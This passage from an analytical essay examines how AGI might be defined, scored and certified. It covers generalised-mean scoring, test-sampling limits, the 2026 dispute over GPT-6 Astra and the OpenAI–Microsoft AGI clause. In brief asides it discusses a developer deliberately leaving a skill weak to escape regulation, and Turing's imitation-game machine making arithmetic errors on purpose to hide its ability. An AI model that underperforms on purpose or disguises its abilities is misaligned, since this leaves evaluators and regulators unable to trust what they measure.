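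Strength in one ability can also hide weakness in another. A model with no long-term memory can reread a long record of earlier conversations each time it answers, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and do not count them as the missing ability. They argue that rereading everything takes a lot of computation and breaks down on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Someone who only wants the task done might reasonably count a workaround whenever it works. Aguilera Briones argues that evaluators should disclose the discretionary choices in this kind of test, including how they treat memory, what weights they use and how they add up scores.

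Reynolds (2025) criticises the equal weights in *From Checklists to Clusters*. He points out that a system with 90% on speed and 0% on storing memories still earns nine points from speed, and he doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritise breadth and accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

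The choice of domains matters at least as much. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, one standard version of the human model has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. They wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychology but gives sensorimotor ability half of the generality score. A system with no body could score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, whose ten domains include sight and hearing but not touch or bodily movement. The same system could score as little as 50% on the other scale, even with perfect cognitive scores.

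The scale also stops at the level of a highly proficient adult. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics, so becoming ten times better at it would not have raised its score. A system that scored 100% would match such an adult in all ten domains, but the score would not show whether it was smarter than that adult, let alone smarter than specialists. The scale therefore cannot test whether a system meets the first half of the two-part definition.

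### The average and the lowest score

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score could be misleading. A system could score 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, and recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

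Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, builds this worry into the score itself. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages called generalised means:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the scores in the $n$ domains, and $p$ controls how far strong domains can make up for weak ones. At $p = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of $p$ give low scores more influence. The formula is undefined at $p = 0$, where the geometric mean (the $n$th root of the product of the scores) replaces it. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

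Take the machine that scored 95 on theorems, 85 on tax returns, 90 on translation, 60 on bargaining and 30 on noticing an upset friend. At $p = -1$ the calculation is:

$$M_{-1} = \frac{5}{\frac{1}{95}+\frac{1}{85}+\frac{1}{90}+\frac{1}{60}+\frac{1}{30}} \approx \frac{5}{0.0834} \approx 60$$

| Rule | Value of $p$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1 | 72 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 67 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 60 |
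| Lowest score | minus infinity | 30 |

The machine is the same in every row.

Fourati averages $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1 instead of picking a single value. With the earlier version of the GPT-5 scores, this gives 24% instead of 58%, and GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%. GPT-5 gets 50% at $p = 0.5$, 16% at $p = 0$, and roughly zero at $p = -0.5$ and $p = -1$.

Most of this drop comes from the zero for storing memories. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other nine scores are. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive constant, but the result is sensitive to the constant. If he had counted the zero as 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 39% instead of 16%, and the combined score about 36% instead of 24%. He also found that raising the memory score to 30% increases the combined score substantially, to roughly 55% by his formula,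 while the ordinary average rises by only three points. So the 24% is best read as a warning that an essential ability was missing, and is weak evidence that GPT-5 was a quarter of the way to AGI.

Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5 scored about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, and that GPT-4 scored about 6% on another hard benchmark. These figures are closer to his scores than to the ordinary averages. But the comparison covers only two models, and the tests have their own scales, with percentages that depend heavily on how hard the designers made the questions.

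His other argument, that an average is a poor summary of a machine with very uneven scores, is more convincing. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, so an average describes them fairly well, but a machine may have perfect marks in one domain and none in another.

Let $r_i$ be a machine's score on ability $i$ divided by the score of the people it has to beat. The machine is smarter "in every respect" only if the lowest $r_i$ is above 1. Its scores have to be compared with people's scores, not just with each other, because a machine could get 30 out of 100 on its weakest skill and still beat people at it if none of them got more than 20.

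A system can average 100% on the ten-domain scale only by getting full marks in every domain. With a slightly lower average, its lowest score can be much lower. Khoja gave even odds that a company would release a model with an average above 95% by the end of 2028. A model could reach that level with full marks in nine domains and slightly more than half marks in the tenth, which would leave it clearly worse than a well-educated adult at one broad ability.

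The lowest score also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for reasoning included full marks for deduction and none for adaptation, here meaning working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. When Fourati applied a geometric mean *within* the domains, GPT-5's reasoning score dropped from 70% to 19%, and its hearing score fell from about 60% to nearly zero. Adding abilities to the list can lower the minimum but never raise it. Since "every respect" doesn't specify which abilities count, a critic can always propose a narrower skill at which people might still be better.

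### What tests can certify

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, asks whether any system could count as AGI without reference to a particular mix of tasks. He defines AGI by nine conditions, including breadth, learning, robustness and the ability to use tools. Each is relative to a set of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks (how often each comes up), a performance measure, and a limit on resources such as time and computing power. To meet the breadth condition, for example, a system must have at least a specified probability, such as 95%, of reaching a specified standard on a task drawn at random from that distribution.

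He proves that the same system can be AGI under one task distribution and fail under another (his Theorem 6.1). He does this by putting all the weight on a task the system does well, then moving it all to a task the system does badly. The proof is almost trivial, but milder versions of this shift happen in practice. Legg and Hutter put most of the weight on simple environments, Hendrycks and colleagues divide it equally among ten cognitive domains, and the rival scale puts half on sensing and moving.

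Majumdar concludes that statements about when AGI will arrive are undefined unless they specify the tasks. This seems right about a bare announcement that AGI is two years away, but it is a much weaker objection to forecasts such as the Forecasting Research Institute's, which specify the occupations, the share of tasks and the maximum cost.

He also shows that if nobody knows in advance which tasks will come up, the best guarantee about a system's average performance is its score on its worst task (Theorem 6.4), because the distribution of tasks might consist of that task alone. "Smarter than humans in every respect" is likewise a requirement on the system's worst task. It avoids the choice of a distribution, but anyone who wants to verify it has to check every task.

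Some of Majumdar's broader claims go further than his proofs. He writes that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as AGI, but his theorem on this point (6.2) applies only to changes larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If a system may fail on 5% of tasks, the change must be more than 5%. His proof that no system can be robust against every disturbance (6.5) works only if the definition allows no failures.

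His argument about finite testing (6.6) has a sound core. Suppose a system fails on a particular kind of task that makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the distribution. The probability that $n$ randomly drawn tests all miss it is:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If a system fails on 1% of tasks, an evaluator who runs 100 tests chosen at random has a 37% chance of seeing no failures, and needs 299 tests to get that chance below 5%. If the system fails on one task in 10,000, the evaluator needs about 30,000 tests. No finite number of tests brings the chance to zero, so passing them all cannot prove that a system has no failures on a larger set of tasks.

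Majumdar states a stronger result, that in the worst case no rule for interpreting the tests does better than guessing, but the printed proof does not establish it. A weaker version is true, which is that a finite sample can barely distinguish a system whose failure rate is just above the permitted limit from one just below it. Testing works if the failure rate is well away from the limit and the tests are a random sample of the relevant tasks.

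Theorem 7.1 concerns programs that would certify AGI by inspecting another program's code. Majumdar uses Rice's theorem, which establishes that no algorithm can correctly decide, for *every* program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. He infers that an AI system cannot rely on such a procedure to confirm that it, or an improved successor, is AGI. But Rice's theorem rules out only a method that is right about all programs. Programmers often prove properties of individual programs, and an evaluator with a finite list of tasks and a time limit could run the system on the whole list.

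These results mean that a regulator could not certify, from tests alone, that a system is smarter than humans in every respect. It could, however, certify with 95% confidence that a particular version of a system, with particular tools and a fixed time limit, fails on less than 1% of tasks drawn from a published distribution. The 299 tests above would be enough if the system passed all of them. The regulator would have to draw the tasks itself and keep them secret beforehand, since a developer who knew them could train the system to pass.

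Showing that a system does *not* meet the two-part definition is far easier than showing that it does, because one ability at which people reliably do better is enough. A developer who wants to stay outside a rule based on that definition could therefore point to a single weak skill, or leave one unimproved on purpose, even if the system surpassed people at everything the rule was meant to guard against.

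A certificate would also need to lapse when the system's use changes, even if the system itself stays the same. Suppose a regulator permits a failure rate of 5% and a system fails on 1% of the certified mix of tasks. If customers start giving it a new kind of task that it always fails, it will break the limit once those tasks make up slightly more than 4% of its work.

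## Who decides that AGI has been reached

No court, regulator or scientific body has the job of declaring that AGI exists. Company executives announce it, and other people argue about whether they are right. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Android Authority pointed out that OpenAI did not officially call the model AGI.

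Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and promised 400,000 more. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist called the same day for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

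Neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test, and neither was precise about the date. Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. Huang had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March, as Fortune's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026) reported. According to TechSpot, he pointed then to the success of OpenClaw, an AI agent, and on a later earnings call he described the AGI milestone as senseless. Unless Huang changed his standard between March and September, AGI had by that standard already been reached before Astra.

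### What the tests of Astra measured

The AGI Society responded on 10 September by comparing Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. These include making coffee in an unfamiliar house, completing a university course and doing the jobs people are paid to do. The society concluded that there is no generally accepted test for AGI, and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities these tests cover. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain.

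Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, with one setup and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize, which runs the test, explains the difference in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, like a person solving a puzzle who forgets everything between moves except what is on a notepad. The other setup uses an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations to fit.

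The setup mattered more than how hard the model was told to think:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than it did without the adapter at maximum effort. The adapter runs also cost less. The best-scoring one cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

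OpenAI was already arguing about these conditions before Astra. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, it said it was puzzled that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored so poorly on the test after solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. Retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled the score. OpenAI gains from a higher score, but its argument is reasonable, because a test that switches off a product's memory does not measure the product. ARC Prize now publishes both results. It still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the environments in the standard setup, and on that view Astra fell well short.

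Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard setup. The Next Web acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had made this mistake. In the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public it had tested, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The median covers only people who completed the level, so it is a harder standard than the performance of a typical member of the public. It is still far below the performance of the best human player, whom a machine would have to beat on the strict reading of "smarter than humans".

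ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". When it launched its test, it warned that a full score would not prove AGI, and it later wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The test's environments have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. In Information Age, the computer scientist Toby Walsh similarly says that the test covers adaptive reasoning but leaves out many other parts of intelligence. He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because AGI is meant to be general.

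Later results support this caution. By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If a near-perfect score were enough for a system to count as AGI, three companies would have built AGI within eleven weeks, and ARC Prize's puzzle designers would have decided that.

Outsiders have less information for judging OpenAI's other figures. Fortune (2026) reported that the company quietly raised some of Astra's scores during a rare delay in publishing the blog post that announced the model. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that developers can improve their numbers by re-running tests under different conditions. They also criticised the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, for giving "barely any details" about a test of how often Astra makes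 things up. The card omits even the number of questions, so readers cannot calculate how much confidence the score deserves. A score based on 30 questions is far less reliable than the same score based on 3,000.

Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proposed proof, and OpenAI used Astra to formalise and check it. Astra's supporters could also cite this work, but the AGI Society objects to crediting one system with what several systems have done.

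### Marcus's reply and the ten tasks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as writing that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". But in a separate post, which gleem quotes on a physics forum in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that multiple reports suggested the model was "a genuine advance".

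Marcus proposed judging Astra by ten tasks from a bet he had made with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed the terms on 30 December 2024. If AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage gives $20,000. They divided the tasks into three levels of difficulty:

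- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write an accurate short biography or obituary; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- **Experts:** write a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language.
- **The most capable people:** write a book worthy of a Pulitzer prize; write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar; make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel prize; translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

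The two men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that an AI was general. They excluded physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

To pass, a system must do at least two of the four hardest tasks, because the two easier groups contain only six. Hardly any human could do that. Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI, and accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts. It adds that Marcus helped develop a different standard, the ten-domain score of Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult.

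The accusation of moving the goalposts seems unfair as far as the tasks are concerned, since Marcus fixed them 20 months before Astra appeared. But under the bet, eight successes out of ten count as strong evidence of generality, and a system with fewer could still be AGI. *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, a second-hand summary of the dispute, reports that Marcus credits Astra with only one or two. Even if that count is right, Astra fell short of a very demanding standard, which most people who have never written a prize-winning book would also fail to meet.

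### The verdict on Astra

Under a lenient definition, Astra is AGI. Musser recalls that Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Astra can do that, but so could its predecessors, which means that by this definition AGI arrived before September 2026.

An intermediate standard is harder to apply. Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI" level requires a system to match the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks. Astra may well meet this standard. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and OpenAI reports that it took about 40 minutes per task, against 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. But most of the results the AGI Society lists have no human score for comparison. A score of 41.4% on AutomationBench could be poor or excellent, depending on how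 skilled people do on the same test. To settle the matter, an evaluator would have to rank Astra against skilled adults across a broad sample of occupations.

Astra probably does not meet the two-part definition, and nobody has shown that it does. Showing that it meets the first part, being smarter than humans in every respect, would require testing the abilities at which it is weakest and, if "humans" means everyone, comparing its results with the best human scores. Goertzel, who has used the model, told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. This is one person's impression, but a machine smarter than humans in every respect should have been able to surprise him.

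Learning may be another gap. Stratechery's interviewer suggested to Brockman that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after its training ends. Brockman replied that how a system remembers is a detail, and that letting models write things down had taken them "unreasonably far". Someone who agrees with Brockman will accept the adapter score on ARC-AGI-3, while someone who requires the model itself to have the ability will give more weight to the standard score.

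There is even less evidence on whether Astra meets the second half of the definition, the ability to simulate a human. The AGI Society had no Turing test result for this model, and even a good result would show only that Astra could imitate human behaviour. It would not show whether Astra could predict what a particular person would do.

### Why the argument gets worse near the threshold

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared the approach to AGI with driving to explain why people disagree more as the threshold gets closer. In an invented example, two friends set off from Edinburgh for London, 400 miles away. One means the edge of the city and the other means Trafalgar Square, about 15 miles further in. For most of the day they can use the same map and agree about how far they have to go. When they reach the outskirts, they disagree about whether they have arrived, although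 neither has changed their mind.

Deep Blue met almost no definition of AGI, so researchers could use the term without agreeing on what it meant. Astra meets some definitions but not others. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI originally expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

However, the comparison may make the remaining differences look smaller than they are. Fifteen miles is a short drive, but nobody knows how long it will take to get from a system that beats most people at most things to one with no weaknesses. The forecasts described earlier put decades between some milestones that sound similar.

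### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

For several years, a declaration of AGI would also have had legal effects. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and supplied computing infrastructure in exchange for access to OpenAI's technology, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. The agreement covered only what OpenAI called "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft would lose its commercial rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when this had happened, and Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration.

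OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which was too vague for a contract worth billions. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to profit. Under a 2023 agreement, reported by The Information in December 2024, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had the *ability* to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

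This threshold did more to protect investors than to measure intelligence, because it kept OpenAI from ending Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI before its technology could pay investors what they were due. The reported wording requires only the ability to generate the profits, so someone would still have had to judge what an AI system could earn in the future, and that judgment could be disputed.

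OpenAI and Microsoft changed the process in October 2025. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would then have to verify it. Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted until 2030. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology also ran only until AGI. But the verdict mattered less than before, because Microsoft could keep using the models and products through 2032, even after AGI.

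In February 2026, a joint statement published by Microsoft confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged. The terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April do not mention AGI. OpenAI will go on paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue through 2030, up to a maximum total, and the payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Willison concludes from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause has been dropped, and The Decoder also reports its removal.

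| Period | Who decided | What a finding of AGI would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI, reportedly subject to the profit threshold from 2023 | Microsoft's commercial rights would end |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI declares, an expert panel verifies | Revenue payments, exclusivity and access to research methods would end |
| Since 27 April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing in the published terms |

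Brockman spoke of "the AGI era" four months after the term stopped affecting what OpenAI owed Microsoft. In January 2026, an official declaration that AGI had been reached would have started the verification process.

### Interests in the answer

A developer that judges whether its own model is AGI has an interest in the result, and that interest can favour either answer. Suppose a company earns $40 billion a year, pays a partner 20% of it, and may stop paying once it reaches AGI. Declaring AGI three years early would save the company $24 billion and cost the partner the same amount. Suppose instead that the law makes any developer of AGI wait six months for a licence before releasing it. The company then has a strong reason to find that the same model falls slightly short.

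With the clause gone, the incentives in September 2026 were mostly about sales and investment. Huang sells the chips that Astra was trained on. OpenAI had filed confidentially in June for a stock-market listing. At about the same time, its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a statement promising "everyone on Earth a personal AGI" (Fortune, 2026). But the value of such claims can be exaggerated. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that investors did not care about Huang's announcement.

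Companies can also avoid the problem by playing down the term "AGI". Altman called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025, about two months before OpenAI and Microsoft signed an agreement that depended on it. The Decoder reports that he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have since set a different goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and that they plan to "define what that means" when the time comes. A company that defines its goal after seeing the system can choose a definition that the system already meets.

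A company with a stake in the answer can still judge honestly. OpenAI's safety framework sets a "critical" threshold for cyberattack capability, and OpenAI itself judges whether a model has reached it. According to Axios, the company decided that its model Astra might reach the threshold, delayed the release for more safety testing, and then restricted the model's most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. This went against the company's interest, at least in the short term. But outsiders could not have counted on OpenAI to decide this way, and they would have found it hard to tell if it had done the opposite.

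The expert panel of October 2025 could have rejected a premature declaration of AGI, but it had no published power to act before OpenAI made one, so it was no protection against a company that preferred to stay silent. The bet between Marcus and Brundage is better designed. They wrote down the tasks three years before the deadline and agreed to choose the judges jointly, and the judges do not have to wait for a developer's announcement. The bet's weakness is the judges' broad discretion, which matters much more when billions of dollars depend on the result than when $20,000 does.

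A public authority would also need access to unreleased systems, which neither arrangement provides. Days after Brockman and Huang made their claims about Astra, OpenAI revealed that a more capable internal model had produced the proposed Navier–Stokes proof. An authority that could test only released systems would have missed that model.

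## Whether a system better than humans at everything could simulate one

Most of the argument about Astra concerned the first half of the two-part definition, being smarter than humans in every respect. Nobody would need to test the second half, the ability to simulate a human, if it followed from the first. There is a simple argument that it does:

1. Behaving like a particular person is a task.
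2. The system is better than humans at every task.
3. Therefore the system can behave like that person.

In the earlier example, the task is to fill in a political questionnaire as a particular nurse would. If she answers consistently, she scores 100% and no machine can beat her, so on a strict reading the second premise is false of every possible system. It can be true only if we compare the machine with everybody except the nurse. But other people may be bad at this task. If her husband, the best of them, gets 60% of her answers right and the machine gets 65%, the machine beats everyone but her and still gets more than a third of her answers wrong.

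The argument fails because "better than humans" is a comparison, while "can simulate" requires a certain accuracy. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, describes a task at which beating people would mean very little. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and replied with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to a number they had not tried. A random guess has about one chance in 10<sup>16</sup> of being right, so a machine a million times better than that would succeed about once in 10 billion attempts. (Turing was making a different point, that failing to find the laws behind someone's behaviour does not show that there are none.)

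How strongly being better than humans at everything implies being able to simulate one depends on how good people are at that kind of simulation. The inference is fairly strong for behavioural imitation, because almost anyone can pass for a human in a typed conversation, and a machine that did this better than people would be very convincing. It is weak for individual prediction, because people often misjudge even those they know well. It is useless for brain emulation, because no unaided person can do it, so a machine could beat people at it and still do it very badly.

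### The imitation game

Passing for a human is a separate skill from doing things well. Turing proposed his imitation game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?" In the original version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Later in Turing's paper, the machine's opponent is a man, which is closer to the version most people know.

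In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the reply is 105,621, but the correct sum is 105,721. A person could easily make this mistake by forgetting to carry from the tens column to the hundreds. Turing later explains that an interrogator could unmask a machine by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic, so a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose.

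A pocket calculator is better than any human at this sum, but it could not play the game, because nobody has programmed it with the mistakes people make or the time they take. An instant correct answer would reveal that it was a machine, and so would a mistake no person would make, such as answering 12. A system better than humans at every task would presumably know how people make mistakes and how long they take, since a good teacher can often guess where a pupil went wrong. To pass for a person, it would have to use that knowledge and hide its superior arithmetic.

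Turing also considered the objection that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Such a machine could lose the game despite being highly intelligent, so failing the game is poor evidence that a machine lacks intelligence. Turing called the objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well.

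### Predicting a writer's next words

Language models learn from text full of human mistakes, so they can pick up the knowledge a calculator lacks. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, argues that predicting what someone will write can take more ability than writing it. He wrote it to rebut the view, which some people base on how these models learn, that a model trained to imitate human writing cannot become more capable than the writers.

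One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves, such as "8633, 89, 97". The writer of that line only had to choose two primes and multiply them. To predict the rest of the line from "8633", a model has to find the factors, and if it tries each prime in turn, it will reach 89 on the 24th attempt. With much longer primes, the writer's task stays easy while the predictor's becomes vastly harder, and Yudkowsky did not expect GPTs to manage it. But producing a realistic new line is still easy, because it only requires picking two primes and multiplying them.

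Human error can be hard to predict too. Suppose a bookkeeper who adds 34,957 and 70,764 gets the right answer nine times out of ten and forgets to carry the tenth time. Training penalises a model according to the probability $p$ it gave to what the writer actually wrote. The penalty is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a lower number is better. A model that gives the right answer 90% and the bookkeeper's wrong answer 10% has an average penalty of:

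$$0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.9} + 0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.1} \approx 0.47$$

A model that assigns 99.9% to the right answer and 0.1% to the wrong one has an average penalty of about 1.00, so it predicts the bookkeeper less well than the first model does, even though it is better at arithmetic. The first model still has to be able to add in order to assign 90% to the right answer. A program that picks answers according to the first model's probabilities will make the bookkeeper's mistake as often as the bookkeeper does. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who knows you well enough to guess your errors and perform them. Performing them doesn't make her as error-prone as you are.

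Another of his examples shows that a predictor can far surpass people and still be unreliable. Someone makes up a string of nonsense words ending in "mongo". Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has heard the earlier words, and perhaps read the speaker's whole social media history, and gives "mongo" a 20% probability. No human could come close to that, but a mind whose best guesses were right that often would still be wrong four times out of five.

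Yudkowsky went further and wrote that the task GPTs are trained on is "harder than being an actual human". One critic, commenting on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, called this comparison a "type error" because a task's difficulty depends on how well it must be done. Human brains also make predictions, such as of signals from the eye, and predicting those perfectly would be as hard as predicting text perfectly. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* likewise argues that people are predictors in the same sense as language models.

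Yudkowsky replied that he meant only to rebut the idea that learning from human text limits a model to human ability. That narrower claim seems right. It removes one reason to think that language models could never meet the first half of the definition, but it does not show that any model will predict well enough to do so.

### Models as simulators

In the last line of his post, Yudkowsky also denies that GPTs are "Simulators", a term from a writer called Janus. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) develops Janus's idea. It distinguishes the characters from the simulator that plays them, which is the model together with the process that generates text from it. A chatbot typically starts from a hidden description of a helpful assistant, and the model continues the conversation as such a character would.

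The model does not have to settle on one character. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to a chatbot playing twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, while the chatbot may only give answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that fits the answers equally well. In the same way, a conversation usually fits many characters, and each new line narrows the range. Developers can easily make the chatbot commit to an object by letting it write one down in hidden notes.

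The two accounts are largely compatible. A model that assigns probabilities to the bookkeeper's answers is a predictor, and a program that repeatedly draws answers from it simulates the bookkeeper. Neither account limits the model to the abilities of one character. Shanahan and colleagues write that the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of its characters' capacities, though they also call the simulator weaker in one sense, because it has no goals of its own.

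Simulating *someone* is much easier than simulating a chosen person. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a language model as a mixture of possible speakers. In simplified form:

$$p(u \mid c) = \sum_z p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)$$

Here $c$ is the text so far, $u$ is a possible reply, and $z$ is a possible speaker with particular beliefs, moods and goals. Suppose the text describes a 45-year-old nurse, and 60% of the nurses who fit that description would vote for a strike. The ideal model gives "yes" a probability of 60%, which is exactly right for such nurses as a group but doesn't determine how this one will vote. Two runs may produce one nurse who votes yes and another who votes no. Kang and colleagues do not regard this as an error, because a few traits don't specify an individual. A long life story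 narrows the possibilities much further.

They also found that after being trained as helpful assistants, models became less accurate at predicting what people would say next. This training teaches a model to answer in one consistent voice, which makes it more useful but less like the varied people whose text it learned from. So making a system better at many tasks can make it worse at simulating people, at least when its developers are not trying to preserve that ability.

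Long simulations are a further difficulty. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post summarised an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a model can be superb at predicting the next word and still be unable to generate long passages. Each word the model produces may take it slightly further from the human writing it learned from. If it has a 99.9% chance of staying on course at each word, and never recovers from a mistake, it has only a 37% chance of still being on course after 1,000 words. Another commenter replied that people also make mistakes and then correct them, and a model could do the same. This is a good answer for a chess analysis, where the board shows what is correct, but it is less helpful for simulating the nurse, because a model that has drifted out of character may carry on as a plausible but different nurse.

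### The argument from physics

Another argument for the second half of the definition is that a computer can simulate a human because it can simulate any physical thing. People often attribute this idea to the Church–Turing thesis. The thesis concerns Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape by following a finite table of instructions. A *universal* Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine.

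The original thesis is much narrower. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* explains, Turing analysed what human clerks do when they calculate on paper, and argued that a Turing machine could do any such calculation. This does not establish that a machine could reproduce a clerk's other mental abilities, such as a sense of humour. The philosopher Jack Copeland uses the term "Church–Turing fallacy" for the mistake of inferring from the thesis that mental processes are computable. The mistake is easy to make. In the blog post *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a philosopher describes their astonishment at finding it in an encyclopedia entry they had written.

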